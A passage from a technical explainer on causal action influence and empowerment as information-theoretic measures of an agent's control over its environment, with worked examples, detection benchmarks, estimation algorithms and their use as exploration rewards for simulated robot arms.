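Sampling a limited number of actions makes the estimate too low on average. For the lamp, with the true probabilities but only four sampled actions, the average estimate at the button would be 0.587 bits instead of 0.758, partly because all four actions are sometimes the same. With 64 actions, the number Seitzer and colleagues use, it would be 0.749. Calculating the divergence adds another error, because no exact formula exists for the divergence between a Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians. Seitzer and colleagues take the mean of two approximations and replace negative results with zero.

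The Gaussian assumption can push the estimate in the other direction. Suppose the network predicts the change in the lamp as a number, with 1 for a flip and 0 for no flip. The best-fitting Gaussian for waiting is a spike at 0, and for pressing it is a wide curve centred on 0.9. The two curves hardly overlap, so the estimate would be close to 1 bit. The true value is lower because a failed press looks exactly like waiting. A single Gaussian cannot capture this because it cannot represent an outcome that is either 0 or 1. Seitzer and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for the robot tasks they study, where positions vary continuously.

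The training data are another source of bias. If the policy that collected the data never took some of the actions that the program later samples, the network's predictions of their effects are guesses, as they would be with records of the strict robot. Even if the data include all the actions, the model is somewhat biased when the collecting policy isn't uniform. Collecting all the data with random actions would address this bias, but a robot arm that moves at random rarely touches anything. Seitzer and colleagues also considered letting the robot act at random some of the time and training only on those steps, but they got better models by training on all the data and accepting the bias.

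Simulators without noise create a further problem, which affects the size of the estimates more than their ability to detect influence. In such a simulator, the state and the action determine an object's next position exactly. If the action is continuous, such as a force, the mutual information between it and the position it produces is infinite. The estimate remains finite because the network always gives its predictions some variance, and because K actions cannot carry more than log₂ K bits, or 6 bits for K = 64. The number of bits therefore partly reflects how precisely the network predicts.

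### Tests of detection

Seitzer and colleagues tested whether the estimate can tell states where the agent has influence from states where it doesn't. In their simpler environment, 1DSlide, an agent and an object are on a line. The agent has to slide the object to a target by running into it, but cannot go past the middle of the line. To find the true label for a state, they simulated the strongest possible acceleration in each direction and checked whether either made the agent hit the object.

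The other environment, FetchPickAndPlace, is a standard simulation of a robot arm that moves an object on or above a table. Its physics is too complicated for exact labels, so they used approximate ones. They placed the arm's gripper at 133,000 starting positions, applied the largest possible action in each of six directions, and recorded where the gripper ended up. From these records they built, for each state, an ellipsoid of the points the gripper could reach in one step, and enlarged it to allow for the sizes of the gripper and the object. They labeled a state as having influence if the object lay inside the ellipsoid or if contact followed. By this rule, 45.3% of the 375,000 test transitions had influence.

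They compared CAI with three other scores. The entropy score is the same network's average uncertainty about the object's next position. The attention score comes from Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), who estimated influence from a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to an output. The contact score records whether the simulator reports a contact.

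The table gives the average results. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen state with influence scores higher than a randomly chosen state without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision measures the share of the highest-scoring states that have influence, averaged over possible thresholds. Guessing gives roughly the share of states with influence in the data. F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the method detects) at the best threshold.

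| Score | 1DSlide: AUC | 1DSlide: average precision | 1DSlide: F1 | FetchPickAndPlace: AUC | FetchPickAndPlace: average precision | FetchPickAndPlace: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Entropy | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Contacts | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

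CAI scores best on every measure. The attention score is no better than guessing. Its F1 in FetchPickAndPlace is 0.62, the same as labelling every state as one with influence would give. The entropy score does fairly well even though it measures only uncertainty, probably because collisions are hard to predict. The comparison with contacts is less fair, because an arm hovering just above an object has influence by the but-for test and is labelled that way, but a contact sensor cannot detect it. The result shows, as one would hope, that CAI detects possible contact better than a record of actual contact does.

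The test was harder on data from a randomly moving arm, because the arm had influence in only 3.3% of the transitions. CAI's performance dropped, most visibly in precision, though Seitzer and colleagues still call it quite good. Performance also declined gradually as they added more random noise to the observed states. In one recorded episode, the arm touched the object briefly and then hovered near it for a few steps. The arm was labeled as having influence throughout, but the CAI estimate rose only around the moment of contact. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that a better model would fix such cases, and add that the labels will sometimes be wrong.

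Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, tested CAI again on fixed sets of recordings. In a task where an arm pushes two cubes, they assumed that the arm could influence a cube only within 7 cm. CAI reached an AUC of about 0.9, with little variation among ten separately trained networks, while attention weights again did badly.

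Their method also tests detection indirectly. When it detects no influence of the arm on an object, it replaces that object's movements with its movements from another recording to create new training examples. A detection mistake can produce a physically impossible example, such as a kettle that moves without the arm that was carrying it. In a simulated kitchen with unfamiliar starting arrangements, robots trained with CAI-based examples moved the kettle in 81% of attempts and opened the microwave in 75%. The success rates were 18% and 7% with attention-based examples, and 7% and 1% with no added examples.

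However, Armengol Urpí and colleagues had to choose, for each environment, a separate threshold above which a score counts as influence. The best values were 0.05 for pushing, 0.2 for the kitchen and 2.0 for lifting, a fortyfold range, so a threshold from one environment cannot simply be used in another. This range is unsurprising if the score depends on the network's precision as well as on the agent's influence. The kitchen recordings came from skilled operators and contained few random movements, so the researchers added recordings of random actions to keep the network from having to guess.

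### Assumptions, and work that relaxes them

CAI, as Seitzer and colleagues present it, assumes that the agent observes the full state, that this state is already divided into entities, and that the learned model is correct. It also covers only one time step. Research since 2024 has partly relaxed each of these assumptions, but usually gives up something else to do so.

Full observability matters because the training data come mostly from policies that respond to what they observe. If the model's state leaves out something that a policy responded to, the data are confounded. Seitzer and colleagues therefore added the table's angle and rotation to the state in an environment where the table rotates by itself and carries the object along. Han, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical-VAE-based Hindsight to Learn the Causal Dynamics of Factored-POMDPs*, instead try to infer the missing parts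 of the state from what happened both before and afterwards. For example, if the lamp were behind a closed door, the robot could not tell from its own past whether a press had worked, but it could work this out later from the light in the room.

Han and colleagues infer the hidden variables, then calculate the CMI for each possible arrow and keep the arrows that score above a threshold. In an environment they built to test the method, it recovered the true graph better than methods that use only the past or only one later step. But it needs complete recordings, including what happens later, so a robot can't use it in the middle of a task. It also produces one graph for the whole environment, which doesn't show whether the robot can affect the lamp at a given moment.

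In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) look beyond a single step and don't assume that someone has already separated the variables an agent can affect from those it cannot. They record 80 runs under a simple probing policy and 80 under uniformly random actions, and measure how much each observed variable changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps. A variable that changes by significantly different amounts in the two sets of runs must depend on the actions. A test over 5 or 10 steps could find a lamp that lights up only some steps after a press. CAI would miss it unless the state included the signal in the wires.

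They tried this on simulated robots whose observations included up to 100 irrelevant variables, and it identified the controllable variables with an average F1 of 0.95. In a further experiment, a hidden process affected both the actions and 12 of the irrelevant variables. With this confounding, the F1 of plain mutual information fell from 0.919 to 0.403, while their own method scored 0.949. CMI estimated from ordinary data scored only 0.498 without confounding and 0.455 with it, so confounding explains only a small part of its failure. This doesn't count directly against CAI, which averages over uniformly sampled actions, but it shows that CMI can be hard to estimate.

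The method of Liu and colleagues almost entirely missed variables whose average level depended on the actions but whose step-to-step changes did not, until they added a second test for average levels. Like the method of Han and colleagues, it gives a single answer for each environment, so it would classify the lamp as controllable even when the robot is far from the button.

Dividing the state into entities carelessly can ruin the measure. The standard state of FetchPickAndPlace includes the object's position relative to the gripper. If a designer treated that number as part of the object, the measure would show the arm influencing the object whenever the arm moved, so Armengol Urpí and colleagues left out such relative positions. In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) present a program that learns the division from images. They too use a lamp as an illustration,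 with one switch for power and another for colour. One can separate the lamp's brightness from its colour by pressing only the power switch and comparing the result with pressing neither. Their program likewise compares each action with doing nothing, and learns variables such that the action changes as few of them as possible.

In DoorKey, a small grid world with a key and a locked door, the learned variables matched the true ones moderately well, with an average score of 0.57 out of 1. The program did not recover the door's vertical position, which the agent cannot change. Leaving it out is reasonable when measuring influence, but the agent still needs to know where the door is.

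Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues' approach requires an action that does nothing, a requirement Seitzer and colleagues wanted to avoid. Where such an action exists, comparing other actions with it has an advantage over the but-for test. An arm that moves away from an object leaves it just as inaction would, so the movement counts as having no effect on the object. But divergence is an awkward measure of the difference, because the lamp never flips when the robot waits, which makes the divergence of pressing from waiting infinite.

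An arm often affects one object through another, so measuring influence between entities is another way to look beyond a single step. Seitzer and colleagues left this to future work. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a CMI test to every pair of objects at each time step. The test predicts one object's next state twice, once using all the inputs and once leaving out the other object, and compares the two predictions. A chain of these links could show that an arm that can reach only a tray also affects the cup standing on it, though it would not by itself give the number of bits that pass from the arm to the cup.

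The assumption of a correct model is the hardest to remove, because every estimate of CAI depends on predictions for actions that the robot has not taken in exactly that state. Seitzer and colleagues report that neural networks sometimes fail to learn any connection between actions and objects. *CAIMAN* (2025), which applies CAI to robots that move objects while walking, reduces how much the network has to learn by starting from a simple geometric model of how the robot and the object move and training the network only to correct that model's errors. This helps where the basic physics is known in advance, as with a robot pushing a box.

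## Empowerment: the most influence an agent could have

When the lamp robot gained eight actions that do nothing to the button, its CAI there fell from 0.758 to 0.390 bits, although it could still affect the lamp as much as before. Empowerment avoids this because it doesn't fix the distribution of actions in advance. It is the maximum mutual information between what an agent does and what it later senses, taken over all possible distributions of its actions.

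Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general measure of how good a situation is for an agent that has no particular task. Their other paper of that year, *A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, gives the examples of sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a person's bank account. These are physically different, but more of any of them gives the agent more options. Salge and colleagues add the example of a corkscrew, which most people prefer to own even when they have no bottle to open.

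### From actions to sensor readings

Let A be the agent's action and O′ what its sensor shows afterwards. One-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from one to the other:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; O′)

For n-step empowerment, a sequence of n actions takes the place of the single action, and the sensor reading comes after the last of them:

Eₙ = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ)

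In this basic version, the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and makes no observations until the end, so we can treat each sequence as a single action.

Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity, unlike mutual information, is causal, because it assumes complete control over the input. The calculation sets the actions independently of the state, so the habits that made the strict robot's CMI zero don't affect the result.

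Salge and colleagues distinguish this general empowerment from state-dependent empowerment, which has a separate value for each state:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; O′ | S = s)

General empowerment pools all situations before taking the maximum, which can hide an agent's influence completely. Suppose the sensor shows only the lamp, which is on half of the time, and the robot is near the button half of the time. A press turns the lamp off as often as on, so to someone who doesn't know the state, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whether the robot presses or waits, and general empowerment is 0 bits. Knowing whether the lamp was on, but not where the robot is, raises the figure to 0.283 bits. Knowing both gives 0.763 bits near the button and 0 bits far from it, an average of 0.381 bits. These figures are again calculations on the invented example. More knowledge of the situation can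 never lower the average, a result that Salge and colleagues credit to Capdepuy.

### The maximizing distribution is a probe

The action distribution that achieves the maximum is used to test the channel, and the agent need not follow it. Salge and colleagues stress that an agent driven by empowerment follows a different distribution, since it chooses actions that lead to states where its empowerment is high. A lamp robot of this kind would go to the button and could then leave the lamp alone forever without losing any empowerment.

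*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also uses the maximizing policy to score a state, not to predict what anyone will do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) treats empowerment as a property of the agent's body and surroundings together, and a particular controller may not use all of it.

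### Counting reachable states

In a deterministic world each action has only one possible result, so someone who knows the action has no uncertainty left about the reading. H(O′ | A) is zero, and the mutual information H(O′) − H(O′ | A) is simply H(O′). This entropy is greatest when all the reachable readings are equally likely. The probe can always arrange that by giving each reading the same total probability, however many actions lead to it. Empowerment is then

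E(s) = log₂(number of different readings the agent can bring about).

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of 10 × 10 cells. An agent can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and a move into a wall has no effect. Its sensor shows which cell it is in, so its n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach in n steps.

| Steps | Empowerment in the worst cell (bits) | Empowerment in the best cell (bits) | Cells within reach |
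|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |

There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but even from the best cell they lead to only 46 different cells. Most sequences double back on themselves, so an agent that chose among them uniformly would usually end up close to where it started, and the probe corrects for this.

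Cells with high 10-step empowerment also tend to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covers only ten steps. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows how generally such a relation holds. It can fail if the environment becomes different just beyond the horizon.

The horizon also affects whether empowerment can distinguish between places. With one step, an agent in a tiny room may have the same empowerment as one in an open field. With enough steps, an agent in a 100-cell grid can reach any cell from any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

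An agent's empowerment depends on what it can sense as well as what it can do. In a grid without walls, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it starts. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to this grid. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, which corresponds to about 221 combinations of agent and box positions. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box, even though the agent moves the box just as much as before.

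Klyubin and colleagues intended empowerment to count only the effects an agent can sense. By their definition, a person has no control over a neuron if they never perceive the result of its firing, even if a neurosurgeon can watch it fire. This makes sense for an organism choosing where to go, because it can use only the effects it can detect. But the definition leaves out effects the agent would not notice, which matter to an observer who wants to know what the agent might do to its surroundings. Takahashi and Hayashi allow the full state to replace the sensor reading when it is available, as in a simulator, but ask researchers to state which they used.

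### Finding the best distribution

With noise, counting no longer works, because two actions may lead to overlapping sets of results. The standard method for finding the capacity is then the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published independently in 1972. For state-dependent empowerment it works as follows:

1. Start with a distribution p(a) that gives every action some probability, usually the uniform one.
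2. For each action, calculate the divergence between the prediction given that action and the prediction when the action is unknown: d(a) = D( P(O′ | s, a) ‖ Σ_b p(b) P(O′ | s, b) ).
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2^d(a), then divide all of them by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the average of d(a) under p(a), which is the current estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

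An action whose result differs greatly from the average prediction has a large divergence, so its probability increases. As it becomes more common, the average prediction moves towards its result and its divergence shrinks. The process settles when every action still in use has the same divergence, which equals the capacity. An action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, so every action must start with a positive probability.

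If the sensor shows the lamp, the first round from the uniform distribution is the same calculation as CAI. The rest goes like this for the robot near the button:

| Updates so far | Probability of pressing | Divergence for press (bits) | Divergence for wait (bits) | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.654 | 0.862 | 0.758 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.743 | 0.780 | 0.763 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.759 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
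| Limit | 0.456 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.763 |

The probe presses slightly less than half the time, because a press sometimes fails, which makes it a less reliable signal than a wait. But the gain over uniform actions is only 0.005 bits, hardly worth the extra work. If the robot has eight more useless actions, they and waiting share the probability that waiting had alone, and the result is still 0.763 bits. Klyubin and colleagues call a group of actions with the same effect a single logical action.

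The choice of distribution matters much more in an example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012). An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it chooses uniformly, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the same. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two outcomes. Starting from the uniform distribution, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds this value in a single update. The unusual action has a divergence of log₂ 100, so the update multiplies its probability of 0.01 by 100, and normalization then brings it to 1/2.

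CAI is still greater than zero here, at 0.08 bits, so it correctly indicates that the agent has some influence. But an estimate of CAI could be exactly zero. If a program drew 64 actions at random, as Seitzer and colleagues do, it would miss the unusual one 53% of the time, and even a perfect model would then give an influence of zero. The 0.08 bits does fairly describe what an agent would achieve if it had not yet discovered that one of its actions is special.

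Longer horizons make such cases common. Jung and colleagues calculate both quantities for a world with three states and two actions, where one state is a trap that the agent cannot leave. In another state, the two actions lead to different places, so uniform mutual information and one-step empowerment are both 1 bit. Over five steps there are 32 action sequences, and many end in the trap. Uniform mutual information falls to 0.19 bits, while empowerment stays at 1 bit because the probe does not use the redundant sequences.

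### How CAI and empowerment are related

For one step, there is a fixed order between the two measures, if the sensor shows the whole next state. With uniform actions in state s, the information that the action carries about the next state splits into two parts:

I(A; S′ | s) = I(A; S′ⱼ | s) + I(A; rest of S′ | S′ⱼ, s)

The first part on the right is the CAI for entity j. The second is whatever the action additionally reveals about everything else, and it cannot be negative. CAI is therefore at most the CMI for the whole next state. This CMI, in turn, is the value for one particular distribution of actions, the uniform one, and empowerment is the maximum over all distributions. Hence

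C^j(s) ≤ I(A; S′ | s) under uniform actions ≤ E(s) ≤ log₂(number of actions).

For the robot near the button, the four values are 0.758, 0.758, 0.763 and 1. The first two are equal because neither action affects anything except the lamp.

Empowerment can be lower than CAI if the sensor shows less than the whole state. A robot that cannot see the lamp has an empowerment of zero, but its CAI for the lamp is 0.758 bits. Empowerment can also be lower when measured over several steps, because the effects of an action may fade. If a timer switched the lamp off after a minute, CAI would register the robot's influence, but empowerment measured two minutes ahead would not. In Jung and colleagues' world, empowerment in one state falls from 1.12 bits over two steps to 1.01 bits over five.

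### Bringing the entities back

Empowerment over the whole state does not distinguish an agent's influence on the lamp from its influence on its own posture. Suppose, for example, that the state also includes the position of the robot's arm, which is always down after a press and up after a wait. The action can then be identified with certainty from the arm's position, wherever the robot is.

| Measure (bits) | Near the button | Far from the button |
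|---|---|---|
| CAI for the lamp | 0.758 | 0 |
| Empowerment, with a sensor for the lamp only | 0.763 | 0 |
| Empowerment, with a sensor for lamp and arm | 1 | 1 |

With both the arm and the lamp in view, the robot's empowerment is one bit, the most that two actions allow, even if it can't operate the lamp. The measure therefore no longer distinguishes a robot that can operate the lamp from one that can only wave its arm. Salge and colleagues describe an extreme case where an agent can sense every action it has taken. Every sequence of actions then produces a different reading, so empowerment is the same everywhere.

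The remedy is to choose the sensor, as the second row of the table shows. In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi define "object empowerment" as the capacity from an agent's actions to the state of one object. It corresponds to CAI but uses the best distribution of actions instead of the uniform one, and it extends naturally to several steps.

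Object empowerment distinguishes between two tools for moving a can around a grid. The can sticks to the first tool, a picker, and moves with it. The second tool, a broom, can only push the can. One-step empowerment over the full state is the same whether the can is beside the broom, beside the picker, or far away, because in each case it reflects only the agent's ability to move the tool. Object empowerment is 3 bits when the can is next to the picker, corresponding to eight different positions for the can, and only 1 bit when it is next to the broom.

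Over longer horizons, full-state empowerment near the tools can be higher with the broom than with the picker, because the broom can leave the can behind, which allows more combinations of tool and can positions. Object empowerment was always higher with the picker. Averaged over all states, three-step object empowerment was 0.52 bits with the picker, 0.28 with the broom and 0.23 with no tool.

Rasheed and colleagues acknowledge that more influence over an object is not always useful, since a task may not need any of the additional positions. Someone also has to choose the object. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no adjustment for each new situation, and choosing a sensor by hand partly defeats that aim.

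### Agents that look before they act

The n-step definition assumes an open-loop agent, which carries out its sequence of actions without reacting to what it observes along the way, whereas a closed-loop agent can adapt its later actions.

Suppose the lamp robot stays at the button for two steps and only the final state of the lamp counts. If the robot has to choose both actions in advance, one press flips the lamp with probability 0.9, but two presses leave it flipped with probability only 0.18, because the second usually undoes the first. The second step therefore doesn't increase empowerment, and two-step empowerment is still 0.763 bits. If the robot can look at the lamp after its first press, and press again only if the lamp hasn't changed, it flips the lamp with probability 0.99. The capacity from its choice of plan to the final state of the lamp is then 0.960 bits.

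With feedback, however, the mutual information between the sequence of actions and the sequence of readings no longer measures influence. Suppose the button does nothing, the lamp flickers at random, and the robot presses the button whenever it has just seen the lamp on. Over ten steps, the actions and the lamp's states share 9 bits of information, all because the lamp influences the robot.

Directed information, which Massey introduced in 1990, removes this part. For actions A₁, …, Aₙ and readings O₁, …, Oₙ, it is

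I(A₁:ₙ → O₁:ₙ) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the newest reading, beyond what the earlier readings already reveal. For the robot with the dead button, every term is zero. A similar sum in the other direction, from readings to later actions, gives 9 bits. The two sums always add up to the ordinary mutual information, as Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) recount in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*.

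Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information any policy can produce, including policies that react to what has happened. Abel and colleagues credit this definition to Capdepuy, and *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) applies the same idea to the agent's whole path through the states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the closed-loop value for the full path is at least as high as the open-loop value. This is because the maximization includes fixed sequences of actions, and the path includes the final state.

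But the two versions measure slightly different things. Directed information adds up the effects on every reading along the way, so for the robot's two steps at the button it is 1.526 bits, or 0.763 bits per step. The total is the same whether or not the robot can look, because the best probe is the same at each step. Feedback made the robot better at getting the lamp into a chosen final state, but directed information doesn't measure that improvement. Feedback raises closed-loop empowerment only when the best probe depends on what has happened so far. In a deterministic world, feedback makes no difference, because an agent that knows its starting state can predict everything it will see.

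Most of the work that Salge and colleagues review uses the open-loop version. They expected feedback to matter little in most scenarios and to make the calculation much harder, although they mention an example from Capdepuy in which feedback increases empowerment. Abel and colleagues prefer directed information because it is more general. They also extend it to arbitrary stretches of time, so it could measure how much an agent's actions this morning can influence its observations this afternoon.

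### Continuous systems

Most robots have continuous positions and forces, so without noise their empowerment, like their CAI, can be infinite. Anyone who computes it must therefore assume some noise or a limited resolution. Jung and colleagues add a little noise to simulators that have none.

The simplest approach is to divide each continuous variable into bins and proceed as before, but the bin boundaries can create apparent differences between positions that are really equivalent. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, while the program rounds its position to whole numbers. The agent seems to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0, because a single step from 1.5 can take it across a boundary.

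Jung and colleagues instead learn a model that predicts a Gaussian distribution of each action's result, and run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with divergences estimated from random samples. This avoids the artificial boundaries, but the computation grows with the square of the number of action sequences. For five steps with five actions, each update involves nearly ten million pairs of sequences for each sample. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) concludes that the sampled algorithm requires too much computation for a robot to use while operating. For deterministic worlds, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, save time by trying only a sample of the possible sequences, which makes the agent's decisions somewhat random.

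A faster method assumes that the actions have a roughly linear effect. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, describe it for a single agent before extending it to several:

1. Predict what the system would do if the agent did nothing, and calculate how a small change in each action would alter the state n steps later.
2. Let the probe draw its actions from a Gaussian distribution, with a limit P on their total power so that it cannot use arbitrarily large forces.
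3. Select the parts of the state that the sensor shows, and add Gaussian noise to them.
4. Separate the effect of the actions into independent directions, and divide the power among these in the best way.

If σᵢ is the strength of the effect in direction i relative to the noise, and Pᵢ is the power that the probe spends there, the result in bits is

E(s) ≈ max Σᵢ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ), where the Pᵢ add up to at most P.

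The rule for dividing the power is called water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor. The floor in direction i has height 1/σᵢ², so the water collects first where the agent's effect is strongest. Suppose an arm has σ² = 4 sideways and σ² = 0.5 upwards, so the floors are at 0.25 and 2. With P = 1, the water rises only to 1.25, so all the power goes into the sideways direction. Empowerment is then 1.16 bits, compared with 0.95 bits for an equal split. With P = 4, the water covers both floors and empowerment is 2.14 bits.

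The result also depends on the assumed noise. Halving the noise doubles every σᵢ, which adds almost 1 bit for each direction in which the agent's effect is already strong. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to report the noise or resolution they assume and to keep it the same for all the systems they compare.

The linear approximation works worst for contact between objects. If an arm hovers a centimetre above a cup, a very small change in its movement doesn't affect the cup, so the method gives the arm zero empowerment over it. But the arm could knock the cup over with its next full movement, and CAI with a good model would detect this. For such problems, researchers often train neural networks to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information, particularly to use as a reward for a learning agent.

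## Rewarding influence to guide exploration

A learning agent needs an extra reward of this kind when its task rewards it too rarely. In FetchPickAndPlace, the arm receives a distinct reward only when it gets the object to a target. At first the arm is rarely in a position to affect the object, so nearly all its attempts fail in the same way and it can't tell better attempts from worse ones. The arm has to gain some influence over the object before moving it to a target, so a reward for influence gives the arm something to learn before its first success.

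A reward is intrinsic if the agent can compute it from its own interaction with the environment, without reference to a task. Many intrinsic rewards are for novelty, such as reaching a rarely visited state. A robot arm can collect these rewards by moving through new postures without ever touching an object. Rewarding a robot hand for new distances between it and an object may also not lead to contact, so *ContactExplorer* (2026) rewards new combinations of fingers and the parts of the object they touch.

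### Influence as a bonus, a guide to action and a filter for memories

In 2021, Seitzer and colleagues tested three uses of CAI on simulated robot arms. Their basic agent already used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching whatever position the object ended up in. This helps little if the arm never moved the object. They trained the CAI model on the agent's own data while the agent was learning, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

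The first use was as a bonus:

r(s) = r_task(s) + λ C^j(s),

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With no task reward at all, the arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. Nobody had rewarded lifting, but an arm that holds an object off the table can move it in every direction, so its choice of action makes a large difference to where the object goes. With the task reward restored and a suitable λ, the agent reached a success rate of 60% four times faster than without the bonus.

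When λ was too large, the bonus outweighed the task reward. Suppose the robot in the invented lamp example earns a single reward of 1 for delivering a parcel to another room, and λ is 0.2. Each step beside the button then earns 0.2 × 0.758 = 0.15, so seven steps there are worth more than the delivery. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus changes the problem the agent is solving and may bias its final policy. One remedy is to reduce λ over time. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) suggests another for empowerment, which is to reward only the change in the measure from one state to the next. The robot would then earn a bonus for reaching the button but not for staying there.

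The second use was to choose exploratory actions. The basic agent acted at random 30% of the time. Seitzer and colleagues instead had the agent sample several actions and take the one whose predicted outcome differed most from the average prediction. The agent learned roughly twice as fast, and even a small share of such choices helped. They compare the agent to an experimenter who intervenes to check a belief and corrects it if the result is unexpected.

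The rule favours whichever outcome is unusual, as the lamp shows. At the button, waiting has a larger divergence than pressing, so a robot that followed the rule would wait. If the robot also had the eight useless actions, pressing would have a divergence of 2.67 bits and every other action 0.14, so it would press. Favouring unusual outcomes suits an arm near an object, where contact is unusual because most random movements miss.

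The third use was to choose which past episodes the agent learns from most often. An agent of this type stores its episodes and learns from them repeatedly. Seitzer and colleagues ranked the episodes by total CAI and gave the highest a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on. With 100 stored episodes, the agent would draw on the top-ranked one 19% of the time instead of 1%. They weighted whole episodes because the agent also has to learn which earlier steps led to the contact.

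This was 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as prioritized experience replay, a standard method that replays more often the memories the agent predicted badly. It also did at least as well as a method that ranks episodes by the energy passed to the object, which requires knowing the physics. With all three uses combined, the agent reached 95% success in FetchPickAndPlace after 3,000 episodes.

These results come from simulated tasks that consist of moving one object, which a designer had identified for the program. *CAIMAN* later used CAI as an intrinsic reward for a walking robot on the same kind of task. It includes trials on real hardware, in which the robot pushed a 5.5 kg box measuring about half a metre on each side.

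### Guessing the action from its outcome

CAI requires a model that predicts what will happen next. Mohamed and Rezende avoid this by working in the opposite direction, from the outcome back to the action, which the symmetry of mutual information allows:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The first term is easy to calculate, because the agent knows its own action probabilities. For the second, they train a neural network q to look at the states before and after and guess what the agent did. No guesser can do better on average than the true probabilities, so

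I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′).

The right-hand side is called a variational lower bound. Estimating it requires only a record of what the agent did and what happened, not the transition probabilities.

Suppose the lamp robot stands at the button and chooses its action with a fair coin. An untrained network gives both actions a probability of 1/2 whatever happens, so the bound is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If training leads the network to give a press probability 1 when the lamp changes, but still 1/2 when it doesn't, the bound rises to 0.45 bits. Because presses sometimes fail, the correct probability of a press when the lamp doesn't change is 1/11. Once the network gives this probability too, the bound reaches the true value, 0.758 bits.

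To get from mutual information to empowerment, the program must also find the best distribution of actions. Mohamed and Rezende alternate between two steps, much as the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm does:

1. Train the network to identify the sequence of actions from the states at its beginning and end.
2. Shift probability towards the sequences that the network identifies most reliably.

The method restricts how random the actions may be, because with continuous actions the bound could otherwise grow without limit. Another network learns to output the resulting empowerment directly, so the program does not have to repeat the search in every state.

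This makes much larger problems possible. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm has to list every state, and a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels has about 10¹²⁰ possible values. In rooms with at most 400 states, where empowerment could be calculated exactly, Mohamed and Rezende's estimates from images were highest in the same places as the exact values. In the room where they compared the numbers, the correlation rounded to 1.00.

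An agent then chose, at each step, the action with the highest expected empowerment afterwards. In a maze filling with lava, it walled itself off. In two rooms with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent had it, and then highest near the door. An agent that follows empowerment would therefore fetch the key and go to the door without any reward for opening it.

Learning from experience works only if the agent has already had the relevant experience. If the lamp has never flipped in the robot's data, the network cannot learn that a flip means the button was pressed, or distinguish the button from any other part of the room. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) reports a related difficulty with a later method, which needs data on many action sequences from the regions where empowerment is high. An influence reward can therefore make an agent return to something it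 once affected by accident, but the first effect still depends on luck or some other incentive.

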